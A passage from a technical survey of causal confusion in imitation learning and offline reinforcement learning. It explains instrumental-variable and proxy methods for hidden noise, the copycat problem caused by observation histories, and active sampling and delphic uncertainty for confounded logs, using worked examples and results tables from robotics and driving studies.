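Suppose that when fuel is expensive, tickets cost $20 more and a flight sells 10 fewer seats. Each extra dollar then reduces sales by half a seat. Holidays don't distort this comparison, because they are equally common whether fuel is cheap or expensive.

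Two-stage regression generalises the calculation. The first stage predicts the ticket price from the fuel price, and the second predicts sales from that predicted price. The predicted price varies only with fuel, so the holidays no longer influence it.

For the pilot, Swamy and colleagues use the previous position, sₜ₋₁, as the instrument. It affects the current position, and the pilot responds only to the current position. It is also independent of uₜ and uₜ₋₁, because neither had moved the aircraft by then. With k = 0.5, the first stage predicts a current position of 0.75·sₜ₋₁. The average action given the previous position is −0.375·sₜ₋₁, so the second stage gives −0.375/0.75 = −0.5, the pilot's true response.

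### Two algorithms for imitation

Real policies are rarely linear, so Swamy and colleagues developed two methods that also work for nonlinear policies. One of them, DoubIL, needs a simulator. It first clones the expert, including the effects of the wind, and uses this flawed policy to simulate new current states from each recorded previous state. It then trains a second policy to predict the recorded action from the simulated states, which contain fresh noise unrelated to the noise in that action.

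(The printed algorithm fits the action to one simulated state at a time. In the wind example that would give a correction of 0.28, because a single simulated position is an inaccurate stand-in for the real one. The version that Swamy and colleagues ran averages the policy's predictions over several simulated states, which gives 0.5.)

ResiduIL works without a simulator. It trains the policy π against a second network f, using

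min over π, max over f of E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ))·f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²].

The second network learns to predict the policy's error from the previous state, while the policy learns to make that error unpredictable. For example, if the aircraft was 4 m to the right one step ago, the pilot steers back on average 0.75 m more than the clone predicts. This pattern disappears only when the policy's correction reaches 0.5.

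Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated running robots. They added fresh noise to each action, plus the noise from the previous step. Both methods came closer than cloning to the expert's intended actions, and on the running robots they nearly matched the expert's reward when they had enough data.

Comparing the cloned policy with the instrumental one can also reveal hidden noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that the cloned action minus the instrumental action equals the average noise in that state. In the wind example the difference is 0.25·sₜ, so when an aircraft is 4 m to the right, the gust is still pushing it right by 1 m per step on average. A large difference could also mean that the instrument is invalid, so this test for noise works only if the other assumptions hold.

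### When the noise lasts longer

If each gust affects three movements instead of two, the previous position already contains part of the wind that affects the current action. It is then no longer a valid instrument, and the learner has to go back two steps. The linear example gives these corrections per metre of drift:

| Method | Gusts affect two actions | Gusts affect three actions |
|---|---|---|
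| Pilot's true correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cloning | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Instrument from one step earlier | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Instrument from two steps earlier | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Older positions are safer but less correlated with the current one. When gusts affect two actions, the current position has a correlation of 0.75 with the position one step earlier and 0.38 with the position two steps earlier. The random error of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to this correlation, so halving the correlation requires about four times as much data for the same error.

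The guarantee from Swamy and colleagues depends on the instrument's strength. The policy's shortfall in reward is at most cκεT², where T is the length of the task, c depends on the noise distribution, and ε is the part of the policy's error that the instrument can detect. The factor κ, called ill-posedness, is the largest possible ratio of the true error to the detectable error. For a simulated brick sliding on ice, an upper bound on κ rose as the noise lasted longer. Swamy and colleagues did not measure how much reward the policy lost as a result.

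The T² is a reminder that removing the noise doesn't remove covariate shift, so the remaining errors can still compound.

### Noise combined with private knowledge

The people who set ticket prices may know about seasonal demand that the records leave out, while fluctuating operating costs, which they can't foresee, also change the final price. The method of Shao and colleagues, DML-IL, handles both kinds of hidden variable. Its policy infers what the expert knew from the recorded history hₜ, much as other learners infer a fixed context. The older part of the history, up to k steps ago, serves as the instrument. (From here on, k is the number of steps after which the noise is independent of its earlier values.) DML-IL looks for a policy with

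E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

so that its errors average zero whatever happened before the current noise began. One network learns to generate the last k steps from the older history, and the policy then trains on these generated histories instead of the recorded ones.

Shao and colleagues bound the gap in reward between expert and learner by T²(cεν + 2δ). Here ν is the ill-posedness, which never falls as k increases, and δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not δ.

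However, wrong policies can also satisfy the condition above. In the wind example, a policy given both the current and previous positions could use only the previous one and always move by −0.375·sₜ₋₁. Its errors average zero for every previous position, but it isn't the pilot's rule. DML-IL could learn a similarly wrong policy, because its policies' inputs include the old states that serve as the instrument. If the policy class contains such a rule, ν is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The evidence for DML-IL is therefore mainly experimental.

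The experiments used 40 recorded runs of 500 steps each, in a ticket-pricing task and with three simulated robots following a changing target speed. Only the expert saw the target speed, but the learner could infer it from the history because the researchers had rescaled the recorded positions by it. DML-IL scored higher than plain cloning, cloning with a history, and ResiduIL in all four tasks. In the pricing task, both kinds of cloning did little better than random play, so the history didn't help until the noise was accounted for. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL's lead over ResiduIL in that task nearly disappeared, because a history that old contains little information about current demand.

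Shao and colleagues also tested what happens if the engineer underestimates the noise's length. The true length was 10 steps, and a score of 1 represents the expert without noise.

| Assumed length of noise | Half-cheetah robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 steps | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 steps | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 steps | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.07 |

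A moderate error had little effect on the robot, but larger errors made it abruptly worse. The pricing policy declined steadily as the error grew. Guessing too high keeps the instrument valid but can make it useless. If gusts affect two actions and the pilot corrects all of the drift at every step, the current position has no correlation with the position two steps earlier. If a steady wind blows from one side for the whole flight, no earlier position is independent of it, so there is no valid instrument.

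### Testing whether an instrument is valid

Shao and colleagues say that how long the noise lasts generally can't be verified from recordings. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) show that it can be verified under further assumptions. Their method, C2L, fits a policy with a past state as the instrument and checks whether the policy's errors are independent of that state. The errors pass this test if the instrument is valid, because they are then pure noise, whereas an invalid instrument produces a wrong policy whose errors still contain part of the expert's response. C2L starts with the most recent past state and tries earlier ones until one passes.

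The fitting makes the average error zero for every value of the past state, so the test has to detect some other dependence, such as errors that vary more after some states than others. In a linear system with normally distributed noise, no other dependence can exist. If gusts affected three actions, the previous position would therefore pass the test, even though it gives a correction of 0.34 instead of 0.5. Zeng and colleagues prove that the test can't work in this case, and for linear systems they require some of the noise to be non-normal. For nonlinear systems, their condition amounts to saying that an invalid instrument always leaves a dependence, which is close to assuming that the test works.

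On the lander and the two running robots, with noise that affected the actions for three to seven steps, C2L eventually identified the right instrument more than 80% of the time, and about 90% on the robots. With few recordings, a test like this can miss a real dependence and accept a state that is too recent as the instrument. C2L's policies still beat those from cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL, especially when demonstrations were scarce. C2L trains its policies much as DoubIL and ResiduIL do, so its lead probably comes from the choice of instrument. Zeng and colleagues warn that C2L may do worse if the noise's behavior changes over time.

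### Noise that doesn't add

All three methods treat the recorded action as the intended action plus noise. This roughly describes wind, and costs that a company adds to a price. But a motor already at full power can't respond to a further push, and sticky brakes may reduce a hard press more than a light one. In such cases the average noise depends on the intended action, so matching average actions no longer recovers the expert's policy. Without another assumption, the recordings can at best give upper and lower limits for that policy.

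Medicine is a disputed case. Swamy and colleagues list intensive care among their examples, where an unrecorded condition such as a fever affects whether a patient gets treatment. Shao and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for much of healthcare, because hidden influences there typically aren't additive. Yes-or-no treatment decisions support their caution, since a fever can change "don't treat" to "treat" but can't add anything to "treat".

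### Errors in the measurements

Noise can also affect the learner's observations rather than the expert's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* considers doctors who respond to a patient's current state s and to an earlier severity u. The learner sees s but has only a noisy measurement w of the severity. The paper's method, CausIL, aims to choose the action that doctors would take most often if someone set the patient's state to s and left the severity as it was.

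Suppose doctors step up treatment when s + u is at least 1. Let u have mean 0 and variance 1, and let s and w each equal u plus independent noise of variance 1. There are three candidate policies:

| Policy | Steps up treatment when |
|---|---|
| CausIL's target | s ≥ 1 |
| Cloning from s | s ≥ 0.67 |
| Cloning from s and w | 4s + w ≥ 3 |

The rule cloned from s has a lower threshold because patients with a high s also tend to have a high u. This rule is useful as long as nothing changes, and no other rule based on s alone agrees with the doctors more often. But it becomes wrong if the relationship between s and u changes, and the rule that uses w becomes wrong at a hospital whose equipment has different errors. CausIL's target depends only on how common each severity is and how doctors respond to it.

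CausIL finds this target without observing u by using the previous state and the noisy measurement as proxies. A proxy has to carry information about the hidden variable, unlike an instrument, which must be independent of it. For each action, CausIL solves for a function of the measurement w and the current state s whose average, among patients with the same previous and current states, equals the share of doctors who took that action. Averaging this function over all the measurements, with s held fixed, gives the probability of the action under do(s). The method requires proxies that can distinguish at least as many levels as the severity has, and measurement errors that are unrelated to the patient's state.

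The researchers tested CausIL on real intensive-care records, with blood lactate as the hidden severity. Because the records don't include treatments, the researchers simulated the doctors' decisions. CausIL's choices matched these decisions more often than those of either kind of cloning, both for sicker patients and after a change in the measurements. That change was extreme, since it reversed the relationship between severity and measurement, and CausIL's final policy doesn't use the measurement at all.

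## How can a policy use its history without repeating its past actions?

Several of the remedies described so far give the policy a memory, and many tasks need one. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving, or the pedestrian who has just walked behind a van. But a sequence of images also reveals what the driver did a moment ago, and a cloned policy can learn to repeat that action instead of responding to the road. The first remedies for this copycat problem tried to keep the past action from dominating the policy. More recent work on robots has found that some policies use their past actions too little, and that long histories often don't hurt performance when there is enough data.

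### The traffic light

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* illustrates the problem with the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. Suppose the driver brakes in the first 150 frames of a 300-frame recording and accelerates in the rest. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only on the frame where the light changes. On the road there is no driver to copy, so the policy repeats its own last action, which was to brake, and the car never drives off.

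A policy is likely to repeat its past actions when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and can be inferred from the history. The last action doesn't have to be an input. In driving, for example, two successive images show whether the car was moving.

Driving researchers reported such behaviour long before it had this name. Swamy and colleagues list Muller and colleagues, who saw it in steering in 2006, and Codevilla and colleagues, who saw it in acceleration in 2019. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), Codevilla and colleagues called it the "inertia problem" and also trained the network to predict the car's speed, which only partly solved the problem.

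### Are clones more repetitive than experts?

*Fighting Copycat Agents* tests for copying in policies cloned from experts on six simulated robots. The policies saw joint positions at two successive moments but no velocities. A small second network predicted the next action of each expert and clone from its previous nine actions alone. On Hopper, the network's mean squared error was 8.60×10⁻³ for the expert and 1.07×10⁻³ for the clone, about eight times lower. The clone was more predictable than the expert on all six robots. Clones with the largest gaps in predictability tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

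This is suggestive, but predictable actions can have other causes. A clone trained on squared error learns the average of what the expert might do, which smooths out random variation. A robot that has fallen over may also behave very predictably.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022). They intervened on the history by taking moments when the car was moving and the cloned policy chose to keep going, and replacing all the earlier images with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to be standing still, although the road ahead was the same. The policy then chose to stop in 40.88% of cases. In those cases, its decision to drive must have depended on the apparent motion, since nothing else had changed.

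### Hiding the past

One early remedy, which Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2019 for the driving system ChauffeurNet, was to hide the history at random during training. Like other kinds of dropout, it has the weakness that the history is visible again once the policy drives. *Fighting Copycat Agents* reports lower rewards with this dropout than with plain cloning on five of the six robots. It suggests that dropout suited its original setting, where the nuisance correlate was a single input, but works badly when the last action has to be pieced together from many inputs.

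The paper's own remedy uses adversarial training. An encoder E turns the history into a list of features e, and a decoder F turns the features into an action. A third network, D, learns to predict the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns to produce features that make D's predictions fail.

Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far, though. At a red light, the features have to convey "brake", and anyone who knows that the car should brake now can guess that it was braking before. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, aₜ. The encoder gains nothing by hiding what the adversary already has, so it removes only the information about aₜ₋₁ that aₜ doesn't supply. When the light turns green, for example, the current action is "accelerate", and a feature that reveals "the car was braking" would help the adversary. The encoder learns to drop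 that feature. The full objective is

min over E and F, max over D of E[L(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL − α·L(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)].

The first term is the ordinary cloning error, where L is squared error, and the last is the adversary's error. The encoder produces a normal distribution with mean μ and draws e from it. KL measures how far that distribution is from a standard normal, and penalising it limits how much information of any kind e can carry.

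| Robot | Plain cloning | Adversary without aₜ | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference on the first two robots but none on Walker2d. On Hopper, DAgger scored 978 after 100 expert queries and 1,120 after 1,000, about the same as the full method.

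The adversary also made the policy worse at predicting the expert's actions. On Hopper, the policy trained without the KL penalty had about ten times the error of plain cloning on held-out expert actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward. The paper reports no significant improvement when the policy takes images as input.

### Giving more weight to moments of change

Wen and colleagues give a condition under which behavioral cloning should produce a policy that copies past actions. Let ε be the fraction of frames where the expert's action can't be predicted from its past actions. A copying policy is wrong only on those frames, so it has lower training error than the best policy for the task whenever that policy is wrong on more than a fraction ε of frames.

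Suppose the action changes on 5 of 1,000 frames. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong on those 5 frames, while a policy that responds to the traffic lights is wrong on 20, spread evenly across the 1,000. Cloning therefore favors the copying policy. If each changepoint counts ten times, the copying policy has 50 weighted errors and the other has about 21, so training favors the policy that responds to the lights.

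To find the changepoints automatically, Wen and colleagues train a small network on past actions alone and measure its error on every frame. They then give the frames with large errors more weight when training the policy. This adds less than 15 minutes of computation even on their largest dataset.

The method was tested in the CARLA driving simulator, in dense traffic, on 100 set routes. When the policy also had a speedometer reading, it completed 42.7% of routes from a single image, 33.0% with a history, and 43.4% with a history and reweighting. Without the speedometer, the figures were 9.2%, 25.7% and 36.8%. Directly supplying the quantity that a single image lacks, in this case speed, can therefore make the history unnecessary, at least in this test.

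One result doesn't fit their explanation. Without the speedometer, the reweighted policy had a lower unweighted error than plain cloning, even on the training data. Plain cloning is trained to minimise exactly that error, so it had not found the best fit available to it. Wen and colleagues suspect that training also settles easily on copying, which means better optimisation might help without any causal remedy.

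Some policies failed to stay in their lane when reweighting gave changepoints too much weight and ordinary frames too little. The method would also emphasise mislabelled frames, because they too look like sudden changes.

### Separating memory from the present

Chuang and colleagues split the policy into two networks. A memory network receives the history and learns to predict the change in action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, known as the residual. A policy network receives the current image and the memory network's internal features, and chooses the action. They block the policy network's training signal from reaching the memory network, which would otherwise learn to pass on the last action.

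The memory network should ideally say as much as possible about the current action beyond what the last action gives. In symbols, it should maximise the conditional mutual information I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). Once aₜ₋₁ is known, knowing aₜ and knowing the change are the same thing, so this equals H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m, aₜ₋₁), where H is entropy, or remaining uncertainty. Dropping aₜ₋₁ from the last term can only increase that uncertainty, and therefore

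I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m).

Training affects only the final term, so predicting the change well raises this lower bound. Raising the bound doesn't guarantee that the features contain nothing about the last action, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge. In their intervention test, their method reduced the share of cases in which the policy wrongly stopped from 40.88% to 16.18%, while reweighting the changepoints reduced it to 22.96%.

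Priming leaves the last action available but gives the network a better shortcut. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) use a small network to roughly predict the action from the current image alone, then give the main network both this prediction and the whole history. They argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions of their inputs early in training, and that roughly copying the prediction is simple and mostly right.

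A small experiment shows that a priming input can lead a network to the right function or the wrong one. The network learned from points on the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x between 0 and 1, where that curve is hard to distinguish from 1.5x⁴ + 2x. When the network also received x⁵ as an input, it continued along the right curve between 1 and 2. When it received x⁴ instead, it followed the wrong one, although the training points were the same.

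The table compares the remedies in CARLA's dense traffic when the policy has no speedometer reading. A timeout means the car didn't crash but failed to arrive in time, often because it stopped and never restarted.

| Method | Routes completed, of 100 | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from the current image | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Cloning from the history | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 36.1 |
| Adversary | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 35.3 |
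| Dropout on the history | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 20.3 |
| Reweighted changepoints | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 24.8 |
| Priming | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Residual prediction | 52.0 ± 2.3 | – |
| DAgger, 150,000 labelled steps | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 23.0 |

The two best offline methods completed more routes than DAgger. But the four papers that proposed the adversary, reweighting, residual prediction and priming share two authors, so their results are not independent confirmation, and all their tests took place in simulators.

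It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the last action. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should fill its features with the information they wanted to remove, the policy still completed 47.0 routes. This kept 13 of the 18 extra routes, so most of the improvement may come from the two-part design. The explanation for priming is clearer, because the policy completed only 37.1 routes when the first network received the whole history instead of one image.

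### Policies that use the past too little

These results came from regression policies, which output one action, usually the average of the plausible ones. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which draw an action at random from the plausible ones. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on both kinds. Regression policies were again more predictable than the demonstrations. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem, with actions that depended on previous ones 10 to 100 times more weakly than the demonstrators' actions did.

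Their remedy, past-token prediction, makes the policy output its past actions as well as its future ones. Given the images from step t − k to step t, it has to produce the actions from step t − k to step t + h. This is nearly the reverse of the adversary, because it rewards the policy for retaining what the adversary would remove. Averaging their results over six simulated tasks gives these success rates:

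| Policy | Two images | Long history | Long history with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 31.3% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Diffusion | 49.5% | 16.5% | 80.7% |

Only the regression policies repeated their past actions, yet a long history doubled their success rate and hurt them on only one of the six tasks. High predictability of actions is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy will fail.

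Torne and colleagues also tested policies on four real-robot tasks, such as moving exactly two scoops to a bowl, which requires the robot to keep count. Diffusion policies with past-token prediction succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 15% for those with almost no history. Policies with a long history but no past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

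The two diagnoses are compatible because a past action can be either a distraction or a useful record. At the traffic light it is a distraction, since the image shows that the driver should now do something else. It is useful when some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A regression policy that stays close to its last action will keep to one side. A diffusion policy samples again each time it plans, so it may start left and then switch to the right. Its actions are then hard to predict from earlier ones, and it needs to rely more on its past actions. Following its earlier choice does no harm, because either side would work.

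### Long histories with more data

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, a June 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues questioned whether long histories need a special remedy at all. They trained close to 200 policies on five simulated tasks, with histories of up to 80 steps. For each task, they used the usual number of demonstrations, half as many and twice as many.

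Longer histories did no harm on a cube-lifting task with any amount of data. On tasks that involved fitting a square nut onto a peg or pushing a T-shaped block into place, long histories hurt performance with half the usual data, but the harm shrank as the data grew. With twice the usual data, the harm on the nut task was no longer statistically significant. This fits the account of Spencer and colleagues, who attribute such failures to covariate shift, which arises because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. They expect cloning to match the expert given enough data, if the network can represent the expert's policy.

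The network design mattered too. Agarwal and colleagues got their best results with cross-attention, which keeps the features of each moment separate so the network can use them individually. A design that merges the whole history into one long list lost more performance when data was scarce, and a transformer often failed badly. Torne and colleagues used a version of that transformer, so the 16.5% in the table above may partly reflect a poor choice of network.

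In one task, the long-history policies could remember what they needed to, but had not learned to push reliably. The robot had to push a block to the centre and then return it to the side it came from, which can't be determined from the final view of the block. With only 24 demonstrations, the policies often failed to complete the pushes, but when they completed them, they usually returned the block to the correct side.

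Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting followed by covariate shift. On the nut task with half the data, and with the design that merges the history, longer histories lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the success rate. This combination is the usual sign of causal confusion, but they didn't test whether the policies were copying past actions, and they say the role of causal confusion in diffusion policies still needs rigorous study.

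They also re-examined past-token prediction and found no consistent benefit from it alone. All their ordinary long-history policies already used it, including those that failed. It worked better when they trained the image encoder on short histories and then froze it, except on the block-returning task. Torne and colleagues had frozen their encoder to save memory and computing time, and did not credit freezing with any of the improvement. The two techniques probably help each other. Freezing alone can't explain the difference between Torne and colleagues' policies with and without past-token prediction, because both had frozen encoders by default.

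For small datasets, Agarwal and colleagues recommend training one policy on histories of varying length, starting with short ones. With half the usual data, this policy's success rate was 1.25 to 2 times that of the best policy with a fixed long history. Priming and frozen encoders also make the network learn to act from recent images before or while it uses the rest of the history, which may be why all three methods help.

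Each result comes from one training run, so chance could account for some of the differences. For the simulated tasks, Agarwal and colleagues also saved up to 13 versions of each policy during training, tested them all and reported the highest success rate. This probably inflates the results most for the policies whose performance varied most.

### Shortening a policy's history

Removing history from a trained policy shows how much the policy uses it. *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) did this with 50 policies for simulated kitchen tasks. Its design compresses everything the robot observes at one step into a single item, so processing long histories still takes little compute. The design has no special remedy for copying past actions.

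Yang and colleagues tested 50 policies trained on histories of up to ten steps. All 50 did worse when given only the current step, by 3.5 to 22.2 percentage points. The policies did about as well with five steps as with ten.

The policies relied on history, but the tasks hardly required it. Yang and colleagues retrained one model size on 300 demonstrations per task, twice for each history length. These are the averages of the two runs:

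| Steps of history in training and testing | Error on held-out actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 47.2% |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 0.138 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.3% |

A policy trained without history did almost as well as one trained with ten steps, but policies trained on ten steps and tested on one succeeded in only 27.9% of trials. Removing an input at test time therefore shows what a policy has learned to depend on, which may be much more than it needs. Lengthening the history from five to ten steps improved prediction but lowered success by about 2.4 points. This is a mild form of the pattern that first drew attention to the copycat problem, though there were only two training runs.

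Memory mattered more in a task where a robot had to sort three blocks by swapping them in a set order, because the current view doesn't always determine the next swap. With a history of 608 steps, or about 146 seconds, the policy succeeded in 95 of 100 trials. When Yang and colleagues cut the history to 32 steps, or about 8 seconds, it succeeded in 28. They didn't retrain the policy on short histories for this task, so some of the drop may again come from testing it with a shorter history than it was trained on.

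### Can an offline remedy be guaranteed to work?

Swamy and colleagues object that the offline copycat remedies lack strong guarantees. They argue that a learner has to practise in the environment to avoid latching onto its early choices, and that gains in simulation may not carry over to the real world.

The five-armed bandit from earlier supports the first point. Suppose its expert never makes a mistake and so always repeats its last pull. An adversary given the current action can't learn anything more about the previous one from the features, so the encoder has nothing to remove. Reweighting has no frames to emphasise because the action never changes. With either method, the learner can still pick an arm at random and repeat it for ever. With residual prediction, every change in action is zero, so the memory network learns nothing about which arm to pull.

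The traffic light is an easier case. The recordings include the moment when the driver's action changes, and the image shows why. In most robot tasks that need memory, the images also show what the policy has to remember. The block's starting side, for instance, is visible in the early images, so the policy doesn't have to infer it from actions. The success of long histories on such tasks is therefore consistent with the theory of Swamy and colleagues, but it suggests that their worst case is not typical of robot manipulation.

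Experiments on real robots partly address their doubt about the real world. Torne and colleagues tested four tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues trained a robot to move two scoops of marshmallows and then press a button. With 100 demonstrations, a history of 92 steps and no past images filtered out, the robot had a high success rate in 20 trials. Sobol Mark and colleagues had used 250 demonstrations for a similar task, though on a different robot, and found that they had to select key images. None of these real-world experiments tested the adversary, reweighting, residual prediction or priming.

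These methods spare the expert from labelling new situations, but choosing between the resulting policies usually still requires running them, even when training is offline. Agarwal and colleagues picked their best simulated policies this way, and error on held-out demonstrations would often have favoured the wrong ones.

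## Does causal confusion remain when the data include rewards or preferences?

Causal confusion can remain even when the recordings include rewards. A reward can show that braking was right in a given frame, but not whether the pedestrian or the brake light made it right. The same is true when people supply the reward indirectly, by saying which of two recorded runs they prefer.

### What rewards leave open

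Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a log of situations, actions, rewards and next situations, without letting the policy act. Most methods estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions afterwards. For each logged step, they move Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q. Because the log can't correct a mistaken estimate for an action nobody took, the maximum tends to favour actions whose values are too high. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common remedy, lowers the estimates for actions that are missing from the log.

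Suppose a driving log includes a large penalty for every collision. The brake light is on in most frames where braking prevents a collision, so a network can predict the rewards fairly well from the light alone. Relying on the light increases the prediction error only in the few frames where the light and a pedestrian don't appear together.

How serious this problem is depends on whether the logged driver saw more than the learner does. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* uses the term "observation-equivalence" for cases where the logged agent and the learner see the same things. The logged rewards for an action then give an unbiased estimate of what the learner would get by taking it, and the main risk is that the network's estimates are wrong in rare situations. If the driver saw more than the learner, these estimates can be biased no matter how large the log is.

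### Practising more on the rare cases

Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a case where the log includes situations in which following a misleading cue fails. In their Traffic-World task, the learner's car follows other vehicles on a grid to a traffic light. A tile in the corner turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front has stopped, much like a brake light. In the log of 7,000 episodes, obeying the tile is the best choice at 98% of the data points, but it fails when, for instance, the learner's car is first in the queue at a red light.

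CQL normally samples training steps from the log uniformly at random. With the tile visible, it needed four times as many training updates to perform as well as it did without the tile. It eventually overcame the confusion, probably because the common cases soon contribute almost no error and the rare ones then dominate training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that causal confusion may come mainly from the training procedure.

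Active sampling speeds this up by replaying informative steps more often. Gupta and colleagues train several Q-networks on the same steps and measure how much they disagree about each action's advantage, which is Q(s, a) minus an average value of the actions in that situation. They use advantages rather than Q-values because two networks can rank the actions identically while one gives every action a higher value. They then draw each step with probability proportional to the variance of its advantage across the networks. In a batch of 512 steps, uniform sampling would include about 10 where obeying the tile is wrong. If those steps had ten times the variance of the others, active sampling would include about 87.

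With the tile visible, active sampling learned about as fast as uniform sampling did without the tile. In a maze task, the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 episodes and at a random place in 200. Active sampling matched uniform sampling's best score in half the training steps, but the final rewards were similar. In the racing game Enduro, with the previous action drawn on the screen, active sampling raised the highest reward by about 40%. Active sampling from 70% of the Enduro log also beat uniform sampling from all of it.

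Enduro was a favourable choice for showing confusion, though. Gupta and colleagues tried the same cue in 20 Atari games, and it confused CQL in only a few. Rewards may therefore often protect a learner against this cue, but Gupta and colleagues report no cloned policies on the same data for comparison.

Sampling can only change how often the network trains on steps already in the log. If no logged car was ever first in the queue at a red light, a policy that followed the tile could fit every step as well as one that followed the traffic light, and reweighting the steps would not distinguish them. A high score can also come from random rewards, which more training cannot make predictable. Gupta and colleagues left such noise to later work.

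Choosing data by what failures look like can also identify the wrong cause. *CUPID* (2025) reports that Demo-SCORE, which learns to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, apparently attributed the failures of the book-pulling robot described earlier to the stacked book rather than the white background. *CUPID* instead estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's success.

### When the log can't determine an action's value

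A hidden confounder creates a problem that better sampling can't solve. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to half their patients and treatment B to the rest, and that 80% recovered after A and 60% after B. Here are two worlds, with invented numbers, that would both produce this log:

| Treatment | World 1, everyone | World 2, mild cases | World 2, severe cases | World 2, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
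| A | 80% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

In World 2, half the cases are mild. The doctors can see how severe each case is, and they give A to 80% of the mild cases and B to 80% of the severe ones. B is the better treatment for every patient, but A looks better in the log because it mostly went to people who were likely to recover anyway. If the log doesn't record severity, adding more patients won't distinguish the two worlds, because the recovery rates of 80% and 60% fit both.

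*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a similar pair of worlds. The paper defines "delphic uncertainty" as the variance of an action's value across the worlds that fit the log. This uncertainty adds to the uncertainty from randomness in the environment and from limited data, and it remains even with unlimited data.

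To estimate it, Pace and colleagues train several models of the log. Each model infers a hidden variable from a patient's whole record and uses it to predict both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. The models have different designs and different starting assumptions about the hidden variable, so they can fit the log equally well and still disagree about a new policy. The variance of their estimates, u(s, a), then lowers CQL's training target:

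Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the example, A's recovery rate is 0.80 in one world and 0.65 in the other, a variance of about 0.0056. B has the same variance, so the penalty doesn't change their order and the learner still picks A. If a third treatment had a recovery rate of 0.70 in both worlds, the learner would switch to it once λ exceeded about 18. This pessimism favours actions whose value the log determines, but the learner still can't tell which world is real. It also depends on the handful of trained models covering the worlds that matter.

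In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Pace and colleagues hid whether patients were diabetic. More data did not reduce the estimated delphic uncertainty, which was highest for drugs that raise blood pressure, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

They also used records of over 33,000 real intensive-care stays. They hid some of the variables from the learner, then used those variables to estimate how well each policy would treat patients. In the table, Γ measures how strongly a hidden variable influenced the doctors, defined as the largest factor by which the probability of a treatment changes with the variable's value.

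| Hidden variable | Γ | Cloning | CQL | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped when the hidden variable mattered a lot and otherwise did little or no harm. Rewards made CQL better than cloning when no variable was hidden, but that advantage disappeared under strong confounding.

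### Assuming the worst

A stricter form of pessimism needs no model of the hidden variable. Doctors gave A to half the patients, and 80% of them recovered. If everyone got A, at least 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, would recover, even if it failed for the other half, and at most 90% would. For B the limits are 30% and 80%. The recovery rates in both worlds in the table fall within these limits.

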